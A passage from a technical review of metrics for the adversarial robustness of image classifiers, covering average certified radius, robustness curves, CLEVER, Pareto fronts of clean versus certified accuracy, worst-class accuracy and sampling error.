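The other model typically wins 45 of the 50 votes. Its lower bound on p_A is the value at which 45 or more votes would occur only 0.1% of the time. *RRISE* (2026) describes this one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound as the usual substitute for the unknown p_A. The bound is about 0.707, and Φ⁻¹(0.707) is 0.544.

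The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 votes. The other model's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, however many votes the evaluator collects. With 100,000 votes, the constant classifier's average certified radius (ACR) is about 1.9.

### Easy images and hard images

A less artificial problem is that ACR increases most when a defence improves on images that are already easy. The radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1, so an increase from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. An image that starts with a p_A of 0 must reach 0.76 to add as much to the average, because it adds nothing until p_A passes one half.

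The certificates are correct, but whether the extra distance should count depends on the attacker. If attackers can move an image by at most 0.5, a certificate that grows from 1.2 to 1.5 gives the user no further protection, yet it adds as much to the total as one that grows from 0.2 to 0.5. At σ = 0.5, one previously misclassified image that reaches the maximum radius of 1.9 offsets nineteen images whose radii fall from 0.1 to 0. Averages of adversarial sparsity can also mislead, because they leave out images that become robust.

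Sun and colleagues looked for signs that this incentive had influenced the design of training methods by comparing how strongly easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images (p_A below one half) affected the network's parameters. In Gaussian training, which simply trains on noisy copies, easy images had 0.45 times the effect of hard ones. In CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, they had 4.28 times the effect. In three other methods, the ratio was between 0.78 and 1.00, so easy images had more relative influence than in Gaussian training, but no more than hard images.

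### Training for a higher average

To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to reproduce years of progress, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

- Partway through training, they discarded every image with a low p_A. At σ = 0.5 they did this at epoch 70 of 150, with a threshold of 0.4, and removed 20% of the training set.
- Every ten epochs, they estimated each image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and then sampled the images with larger radii more often.
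- When the network classified a noisy copy correctly, they used PGD to turn the noise towards an error while keeping its length the same. Gaussian noise of a given length is equally likely to point in any direction, so the altered noise is as probable as the original.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The third row comes from a test that left out the adversarial noise.

| Training method | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
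|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 9.3% |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

With all three changes, ACR rose from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the previous best, but accuracy at radius 0 fell by 9.4 percentage points. ACR averaged 0.759 over three training runs, so the lead over CAT-RS is tiny at this σ. At σ = 0.25 the average was marginally below CAT-RS's, and at σ = 1.0 it was clearly higher, at 0.843 compared with 0.815, even though the method had discarded 42% of the training images. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step reproduced between 85% and 97% of earlier methods' ACR gains over Gaussian training.

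The third row suggests that neglecting hard images does not fully explain why the model does worse. Discarding and reweighting alone barely changed accuracy at radius 0, so the adversarial noise must account for most of the loss at this σ. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding images alone reduced accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

That row is also the clearest example of ACR misranking useful models. At radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the model has higher accuracy than all five specialised methods that Sun and colleagues tested for comparison, but all five have a higher ACR. ACR would therefore rank it last of the six, even though it is the best model for a user concerned about attacks of up to 0.5.

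Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. Their own method raised accuracy at radius 1.75 from 4.8% to 23.0%, and earlier methods made similar gains. They object that ACR combines these gains with the losses at small radii into a single total.

### Curves instead of an average

Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements. If every paper uses the same number of votes and the same confidence level, they would report the best certified accuracy that a training method achieves at each radius with any σ. The best σ depends on the radius, so this simulates a user who decides on a radius and then picks the most suitable network. Their CIFAR-10 results give these figures:

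| Radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 14.2% | 16.1% |

The method designed to exploit ACR has the highest accuracy of all seven methods at every listed radius from 0.25 to 2.5. Some of its leads are too small to matter, such as its lead over CAT-RS at 0.5, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. Even so, ranking the methods by this replacement metric would put the same method first at almost every radius, which weakens the claim that its high ACR meant little. The method does lose accuracy at radius 0, where it is nearly five points behind Gaussian training.

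No single network achieves all the figures in any column of this table. The networks trained at σ = 0.25 have the best figures at small radii, but they cannot certify any image at radius 1.0. A user choosing one network to deploy needs the separate curve for each σ.

The second replacement, for evaluators who use different numbers of votes, is the distribution of p_A. For each value p between 0.5 and 1, it gives the fraction of test images for which the model assigns the true label to at least a fraction p of the noisy copies. Researchers would measure it once with a large number of votes, such as 100,000. Anyone could then calculate the certified accuracy for fewer votes without running the model again.

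One of Sun and colleagues' networks, at σ = 1.0, has a certified accuracy of 36.5% at radius 0.5 with 100,000 votes per image. With only 100 votes per image and a 1% chance of error allowed, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81 to be certified at that radius. Based on the distribution of p_A, 31.6% of the images reach this level, which is therefore the expected certified accuracy.

For a fixed σ and many votes, this distribution contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy against radius. A radius r corresponds to a p_A of Φ(r/σ), so switching between them only relabels the horizontal axis. Comparing networks with different values of σ requires the radius on that axis, because doubling σ doubles the radius that a given p_A certifies. ACR can also be computed from the distribution. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which still uses ACR, writes it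 as the radius averaged over the distribution of p_A.

### When curves cross

A model whose curve is higher at every radius is better against any attacker in that norm. It also scores higher on ACR and on any other metric that never gives less credit for a larger radius. Sun and colleagues found several pairs of models where one is higher at every radius. For example, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, another specialised method, at every radius when σ = 0.5.

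The certified accuracy curves of many other pairs of models also cross. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training has higher certified accuracy than Sun and colleagues' method at radii up to about 0.35, and lower accuracy beyond that. Sun and colleagues conclude that when two models' curves cross, neither model is better in general. An average would still rank one of them first, but the ranking would depend on how much weight each radius gets, and the user may not agree with that weighting. Benchmark designers can instead choose the radius that matters before they see any results, or list models whose curves cross as unranked.

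The data limit which radii make sense. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The smallest L∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They treat these distances as the radii at which a classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness, but the trade-off starts at half the distance, where the regions of permitted perturbations around the two images first meet. For the traffic signs that is about 9/255, so the 8/255 radius customary for CIFAR-10 would be close to the limit for that dataset.

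The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 3.61 apart in L2, so no model can be correct and stable around both images at a radius above about 1.8. The constant classifier's radius of 7.6 at σ = 2 is large enough to include images of other classes, and average certified radius (ACR) counts all of it.

### Curves measured by attack

Evaluators can draw similar curves for models that have no certificates. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified against the size of the permitted change. The data can come from a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the nearest error to each input, whereas a standard attack looks for any error within a fixed radius. The distances found by a minimum-norm attack give the accuracy at every radius. Because the attack may miss a nearer error,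 each distance is an upper bound on the true distance, and the accuracy curve is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

Plotting accuracy against radius avoids having to pick a single radius, but the curve still depends on the choice of norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. For a curved decision boundary, it can also change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, every point is the same L2 distance from the boundary, so accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a single L2 radius, while the L1 and L∞ curves fall in several steps.

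Risse and colleagues show how much a ranking can depend on the radius. They used PGD to attack small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with four robust methods. Adversarial training ranked first at an L∞ radius of 1/255, with 62% accuracy, third at 4/255, with 32%, and last at 8/255, with 8%. A method that trains on a provable bound rose from third to first over the same radii, with accuracies of 57%, 43% and 27%. The networks had not all been trained for the same threat model, which may explain some of the changes in rank.

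Risse and colleagues also prove that there can be any number of crossings. For any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every radius on one list and the second is more robust at every radius on the other. Of the 22 papers they checked from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one radius.

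In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to build a benchmark on such curves. They combined several minimum-norm attacks, including a version of AutoAttack's PGD that tightens its perturbation limit after each success and loosens it after each failure. An algorithm divided a fixed number of model queries among the attacks, repeatedly giving more to whichever would improve the result most per query. They designed these combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

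Searching for the nearest error did not make the attacks much weaker at the usual radii. With 12,000 queries per image, the L2 combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test models and lowered their accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The L∞ combination was at least as strong on only 5 of the 13, but the average difference was just 0.2 points.

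Scionis and colleagues then ranked models at ten radii. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of this instability is unsurprising, because the radii range from very small ones, where clean accuracy largely decides the order, to large ones, where most models fail. Sampling error also matters, since an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Under L∞, they saw only one pair of models change places beyond the customary radius.

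### Another average

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to produce a single ranking from these curves. They imagine an ideal model that resists attack on each image up to the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve.

The second area is the same for every model, so the ranking depends only on the first. The first area is the average distance to the nearest error the attacks found, with misclassified images counted as 0. The index therefore ranks models by an attack-based version of ACR, and gains at large distances can again offset losses at small ones.

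The index changes the ranking much more under L2 than under L∞. For CIFAR-10 under L∞, the order is nearly the same as AutoAttack's at 8/255, and no model with any remaining accuracy moves more than two places. Under L2, a model trained against L1 attacks has 62.2% accuracy at radius 0.5, which puts it 14th of 20, but it comes third on the index because its accuracy falls slowly at larger radii. Another model, trained against L∞ attacks, has 71.1% accuracy at radius 0.5 and drops from fourth place to eighth. If attackers are limited to radius 0.5, the second model is the better choice by almost nine points.

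A constant classifier would make the index unusable, because no change to an image it gets right can fool it. The ideal model would then resist changes of any size on those images, and its area would be infinite. Scionis and colleagues reduce this risk by releasing a fixed pool of reference models. They also warn that the area under a curve does not show whether a model is strong at small distances or large ones, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

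### An estimate in place of a bound

Researchers tried to replace attacks with a distance score before ACR became popular. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, which uses the principle behind Lipschitz certificates to estimate how far the nearest error must be from an image. For example, if the model's margin between two classes is 2 and the margin's gradient is no larger than 10 nearby, the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.2.

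CLEVER estimates the largest gradient by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random points around the image and record the largest gradient among them.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a statistical distribution for extreme values to the recorded maxima, and take its upper limit as the largest gradient anywhere in the region.
4. Divide the margin by this limit.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds every colour value to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, vulnerable network. As with thermometer encoding, the gradient is then zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER treats the model as constant and gives it an excellent score. CLEVER is meant for functions without sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep,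 narrow ramp satisfies that condition, and the sampled points are still almost as unlikely to fall where the gradient is nonzero.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that evaluators are supposed to know how the model works, so they can replace the gradient of the rounding step with an approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. On an ImageNet network, the average score for the most likely wrong class was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither defence raised its score by hiding the gradient. Weng and colleagues concluded that this answered the objection.

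The correction answers only part of Goodfellow's objection. It works when the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient, and Goodfellow had already accepted that someone aware of the problem might get reasonable estimates. He also objected that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the samples missed the steep places. An attack can fail for the same reason, but its result is still a valid upper bound. A CLEVER score may be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

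### Gaming a fixed radius

Once a benchmark ranks defences by a metric, designers will train for it, select models by it and choose evaluation settings that favour their own defences. A headline metric has to stay informative when they do this. Accuracy at a fixed radius is less vulnerable than ACR to some of these tactics, but not to all of them.

A constant classifier gains much less from certified accuracy, because it can never score above 10% on CIFAR-10. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy partly because it penalises both wrong answers and abstentions. This protection depends on balanced data, though. If 90% of the test traffic were harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a certified accuracy of 90%.

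A fixed-radius benchmark also has to use a radius small enough that good defences score well above the share of the largest class. Otherwise, a useless model can outscore them. Gaussian training at σ = 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 2.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.5, while the constant classifier would score 10%. ACR ranks the two correctly, at 0.534 for Gaussian training and 0.38 for the constant classifier.

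Certified accuracy also depends on the number of votes. In the two-class example, with a radius of 0.6 and 50 votes, the certificates of the model with a p_A of 0.9 typically fall just short of the radius on every image, so it scores 0% while the constant classifier scores 50%. With 100 votes, the model scores close to 100%. More votes do not reverse the order again, whereas with ACR they do. But at any radius above 1.28, the constant classifier scores higher once there are enough votes for its certificates to reach that radius.

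Designers can also train a model for one radius. Risse and colleagues found a bend in the accuracy curves of two models, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, at about the radius used in training. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond that distance and little further. Such a model withstands attacks within the stated limit, so its score is correct, but it may fail against a slightly stronger attack. Accuracy curves can reveal this problem, although, as Risse and colleagues say, they cannot prevent it.

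Finally, a fixed radius allows a designer to neglect hard images. An image certified to radius 0.49 counts for no more at radius 0.5 than a misclassified one, so a designer can let it become misclassified without lowering the score. For example, at σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has 4.8 points higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training at radius 0.5, but 6.4 points lower accuracy at radius 0. The trade is more limited than under ACR because each image counts at most once. A designer who loses an image at the chosen radius can make up for it only by making another image robust at that radius, not by extending certificates that were already long enough.

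## What to report beside accuracy

A second metric is worth reporting beside certified accuracy when it can change which defence a reader would choose. A reader who knew only that two defences had certified accuracies of 64.5% and 64.1% would choose the first, but might choose the second if its clean accuracy, measured on unmodified images, were two percentage points higher. Worst-class accuracy, the computation needed per prediction and the margin of error can also change the choice.

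### Clean accuracy and Pareto fronts

Methods of certified training have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss)

A larger α generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate on unmodified images. One method can therefore produce many networks, and a published score describes only one of them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) objects that researchers choose this network by different rules. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy alone, De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most other papers don't disclose their rule.

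Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. These are four of their CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 2/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | On the front of these four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, first setting | 81.96% | 64.11% | yes |
| SABR, second setting | 80.15% | 64.44% | yes |
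| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | no |

The CROWN-IBP network is worse than each of the others on both measures, so nobody concerned with these two numbers would choose it. MTL-IBP ranks first by certified accuracy. But many users would prefer the SABR network with 81.96% clean accuracy, which classifies 209 more of the 10,000 unmodified test images correctly and has only 43 fewer correct certified answers.

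The search for each method's front is automatic:

1. The team sets minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to keep the search away from networks of little use.
2. An optimiser picks a combination of settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the method's own trade-off setting. It trains a network and measures its clean accuracy and the share of images that fast verifiers can certify.
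3. From the results so far, the optimiser predicts which combination would extend the front most, and tries that next. It runs 100 trials from each of three random starts.
4. The team merges the three fronts, thins out networks with nearly identical scores, and runs a slower and more precise verifier on the rest, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Kaulen and colleagues applied this procedure to IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy from CTBENCH's 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the best certified accuracy, from MTL-IBP, rose from 27.73% to 30.67%, and that network's clean accuracy rose by almost four points. Much of the apparent difference between methods therefore came from poor tuning.

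On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP reached very similar trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The IBP network with the highest listed certified accuracy had 98.52% clean and 94.00% certified accuracy. One SABR network had 98.75% and 93.55%, and one MTL-IBP network had 98.66% and 93.73%. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that this kind of training has reached its limit on MNIST, and they ask researchers to treat small reported gains there with caution.

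At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contributed networks to the combined front. Among the networks Kaulen and colleagues list, SABR has the highest clean accuracy (56.06%) and IBP the highest certified accuracy (35.35%). However, they write that IBP is among the best choices at this radius for high clean accuracy. They list only two networks per method, so the full fronts may look different.

A front found by search may understate what a method can do. On MNIST, the listed CROWN-IBP networks are worse on both measures than the one in CTBENCH, which has 98.48% clean and 93.90% certified accuracy. The search also uses fast verifiers, which can rank networks quite differently from a precise verifier, as CTBENCH showed. For the networks they kept, Kaulen and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.76 between the two kinds of verifier. For MTL-IBP at 2/255 it was only 0.33, so the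 search may have discarded some of that method's best networks.

Like earlier researchers, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, which they call "clearly problematic". They repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning and the test set only for the final scores. The resulting fronts were worse than the originals throughout at 2/255 and almost throughout at 8/255. If these networks trained on only the remaining four fifths, the smaller training set would explain part of the decline. The rest measures how much tuning on the test set inflates published scores.

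### Which ordinary model to compare with

A clean accuracy of 84% might be two points or ten points below what the same network would achieve without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary versions of the same networks. The ordinary models come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and from standard model libraries and papers. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

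| RobustBench category | Robust models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a related architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
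| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The average loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best ordinary model, but from 4.0 to 14.0 against an exact match. On ImageNet, using the exact match as the baseline roughly halves the loss. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, reaches 91.0% accuracy, but its developers trained it on billions of additional images. A comparison with CoCa therefore measures the effect of the extra images and a different design, as well as the accuracy lost to robustness.

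The baseline matters even more for error rates. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under L∞ has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so it misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images. That is about 13 times the error rate of the best ordinary model, which has an accuracy of 99.5%, but only 1.6 times that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, with 96.0%. (The robust model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, slightly above the 74% that other sources give as the record.)

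Bunzel says that matching by architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training. It comes closer than the other comparisons, but many of the robust models used extra or computer-generated images in training, while the ordinary networks often followed older recipes without them. A related architecture can also be a poor substitute for the same one. The most robust L2 model on CIFAR-10 appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, but it is a WideResNet-70-16 and the counterpart is a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The cleanest test would train the same network on the same data with and without the defence.

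The loss in clean accuracy from a matched baseline is also a poor basis for ranking defences. Suppose two defences have the same robust accuracy. Defence A has 90% clean accuracy on an architecture that normally achieves 96%, and defence B has 88% on one that normally achieves 91%. B loses three points and A loses six, but A still classifies more clean inputs correctly. A designer could also shrink the reported loss by starting with a weak architecture. Anyone choosing a model needs the clean accuracy itself, though the matched loss helps researchers see how much a training method reduces it.

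### The worst class

Clean and robust accuracy are averages over classes, so they can hide a class that the defence barely protects. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) describes this in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. For cars, the best class, the error rate was 6.1% on unmodified images and 34.3% under attack. Adversarial training reduced errors under attack much less for cats and dogs. The paper reports similar patterns with a larger network, L2 attacks, a dataset of house numbers and randomized smoothing.

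It calls the differences between classes negligible after ordinary training. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found them in ordinarily trained networks too, even when every class has the same number of training images, but they agree that adversarial training tends to widen them. They warn that an attacker could target the weakest class, which would be especially dangerous if that class were "human" in a self-driving car. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) is entirely about these differences.

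Suppose two models each have a certified accuracy of 60% on ten equally common classes:

| Model | Cats | Dogs | Each of the other eight classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

Models A and B have the same overall certified accuracy. If half the images in use are cats and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes, A's certified accuracy is about 58% and B's about 42%. If none are cats or dogs, B is better, at 70% to A's 61%. The overall figure is a fair summary only for a user whose images have the same mix of classes as the test set and for whom errors in every class matter equally.

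More recent methods aim to raise accuracy on the weakest classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) tests one on CIFAR-10 and reports large gains for cats and deer, the most vulnerable classes, with slight losses for some of the strongest. It also reports lower variance between classes than every rival method under three kinds of attack. The accuracy of the weakest class is a safer target than variance, because a designer can reduce variance by making the strong classes worse, and a model that fails equally on all classes has zero variance.

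Worst-class accuracy is hard to measure. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about three points. Picking the lowest of ten scores also biases the estimate downward. If the true accuracy were 60% in every class, the lowest measured score would still average about 57.6%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 validation images in each, it would fall below 40% by chance alone. With that many classes, it would be better to report a low percentile of the class scores or to group similar classes.

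### How smoothing shrinks a class

Randomized smoothing can harm some classes by shrinking the regions assigned to them. Suppose a base classifier assigns the points between −1 and 1 on a line to one class and all other points to another. Just inside the edge of the interval, more than half of the noisy copies of a point fall outside, so the smoothed classifier gives the wrong label. When the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, the region shrinks to about ±0.93, and at σ = 1.4 it shrinks to about ±0.48. At σ = 1.5 it vanishes, because most noisy copies of even the centre point fall outside the interval.

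An enclosed class is much easier to lose in many dimensions. If its region were a ball in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its radius would have to exceed about 55σ for even the centre to keep its label. This is an extreme case, because real regions are not balls and may extend far in some directions.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that such shrinking occurs for regions of several shapes and looked for its effects in networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies below are for smoothed predictions on unmodified images.

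| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 |

Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changes the average certified radius but halves accuracy on the worst class. Larger certified radii for easy images offset this loss in the average.

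Training on noisy images reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed a network that had never trained on noise. Its class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96% before smoothing. After smoothing at σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero and one had 98%, so the classifier was close to giving every image the same label.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives an upper limit on the worst class's error, which it presents as the first for smoothed classifiers. The limit depends on the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. The paper's training method adds a penalty based on the matrix's largest eigenvalue to discourage errors concentrated in a few classes.

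### Cost and abstentions

An evaluator has to certify a test set only once, but a deployed network takes computing time for every answer. Networks from certified training need a single run per answer, and the slow verifier is necessary only for users who also want a certificate for each new image. For Kaulen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, verification on a leading graphics card took an average of 7 seconds per image for networks trained with IBP, 27 for CROWN-IBP, 47 for MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR, which is too slow for most live systems.

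Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts nearly unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues say that this cut the running time by more than a factor of ten, but the totals they report fell by a factor of only six or seven, from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. They conclude that designers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of giving verifiers ever more time to certify a few extra images.

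Even without a certificate, a smoothed classifier takes more computation than an ordinary one, because it runs the model on many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses 20 copies per prediction in one test. A certificate customarily uses 100,000, which would take 100 seconds on hardware that processes 1,000 images a second. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing can spread these runs over many processors and works with almost any network, whereas the time and memory needed for bound propagation grow with the size of the network. Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they support fewer architectures and often give smaller certificates.

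A smoothed classifier also abstains more often when it uses few votes. Suppose the most common label gets 60% of the votes. With 100 votes, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is below one half, so the classifier abstains. With 1,000 votes, the bound is about 0.55, so the classifier answers.

Certified accuracy counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures. Imagine two smoothed classifiers that are each right on 60 of 100 images. The first gives 30 wrong answers and abstains 10 times, while the second gives 10 wrong answers and abstains 30 times. Where a person can review the abstentions, the second classifier makes a third as many mistakes but requires 20 more reviews. A system that has to act at once, such as a braking system, may gain nothing from the extra abstentions. Because the value of an abstention depends on the application, a benchmark should publish the rates of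 wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Sampling error

A score on a test set is an estimate of accuracy on new images of the same kind. For a measured accuracy p on N images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / N )

It is widest at 50%:

| Test images | Margin at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 49.0% to 51.0% |

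Because certification is slow, evaluators are tempted to use small test sets. For example, the patch-attack experiments with MRCert used 500 images per dataset. At that size, two models tested on separate images would have to differ by about six percentage points before the difference was clear.

Testing both models on the same images can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose model A succeeds on 250 of 500 images and model B on 265. If B succeeds on 20 images where A fails, and A on 5 where B fails, B's lead is 3.0 points with a margin of ±1.9. The lead is then probably real, although the models' separate intervals overlap for about two thirds of their length. If the models instead disagree on 115 images, 65 in B's favour and 50 in A's, the lead is still 3.0 points but the margin is ±4.2. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a benchmark should also publish the result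 for every image, which takes little space and lets anyone calculate the margin for any pair of models.

None of these margins accounts for random variation between training runs. With 10,000 images and a score near 50%, the standard error from sampling is 0.5 points. Kaulen and colleagues saw a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points from retraining. At that maximum, the combined margin for a training method judged from a single run is about ±1.4 points.

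### Twenty-three metrics

Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) went much further in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, proposing 23 metrics by their count. They argue that evaluators who look only at a model's answers cannot understand a defence's weaknesses, and that this is why new attacks soon defeat so many defences.

Six of the metrics describe the test images, not the model's robustness. Three of these measure neuron coverage. One divides each neuron's output range into 100 sections and calculates the share that the test images reach. The other three measure how visible the attacker's changes are. The remaining metrics cover the model's accuracy under attack, its confidence when it is wrong, its response to common image damage such as blur and snow, the distance to its decision boundary, and how much individual neurons react to an attack.

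Some of these numbers help an evaluator find weaknesses that a single accuracy figure would not show. An undefended ImageNet network had 70.6% accuracy on images that PGD had prepared on a different model, but 0.0% when PGD attacked the network itself. An evaluator who saw only the 70.6% would think the network fairly robust. Guo and colleagues also found that some adversarially trained models give their wrong answers with high confidence, which matters for a system that uses low confidence as a warning.

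Other metrics contradict one another. Empirical Boundary Distance (EBD) measures how far an image can move in random directions before the answer changes. A variant, EBD-2, counts the small steps an attack needs. Higher is better for both. These are the results for ImageNet networks:

| Network | EBD | EBD-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| PAT (adversarial training with PGD) | 18.1 | 3.9 |
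| SAT (standard adversarial training) | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| TRADES | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| ALP (adversarial logit pairing) | 45.2 | 3.0 |

The undefended network beats three of the four defences by EBD but comes last by EBD-2. ALP, which trains a network to give an image and its attacked copy similar scores, ranks first by EBD and next to last by EBD-2. The two metrics measure different things, since a network can resist random noise and still be fooled by a short attack. Guo and colleagues recommend EBD for judging resistance to random noise. AutoAttack left ALP with 0.0% accuracy and TRADES with 0.1%, so neither metric identifies a network that would be safe against a strong attack.

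Guo and colleagues advise choosing metrics to suit the situation and do not combine them into a ranking. Any combination would need weights for quantities as different as a distance, a confidence and a percentage of neurons. Some of the metrics also overlap. The change in accuracy that a defence causes always equals the share of images it newly classifies correctly minus the share it newly misclassifies, so counting all three would give the same effect extra weight.

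More metrics also make it less likely that one defence beats another on all of them. If two defences were equally good and the metrics were independent, one or the other would win on both of two metrics half the time, but on all 23 only about once in four million comparisons. Real metrics are correlated, so one defence would win on all 23 more often than that, but a Pareto front over 23 metrics would still exclude few defences.

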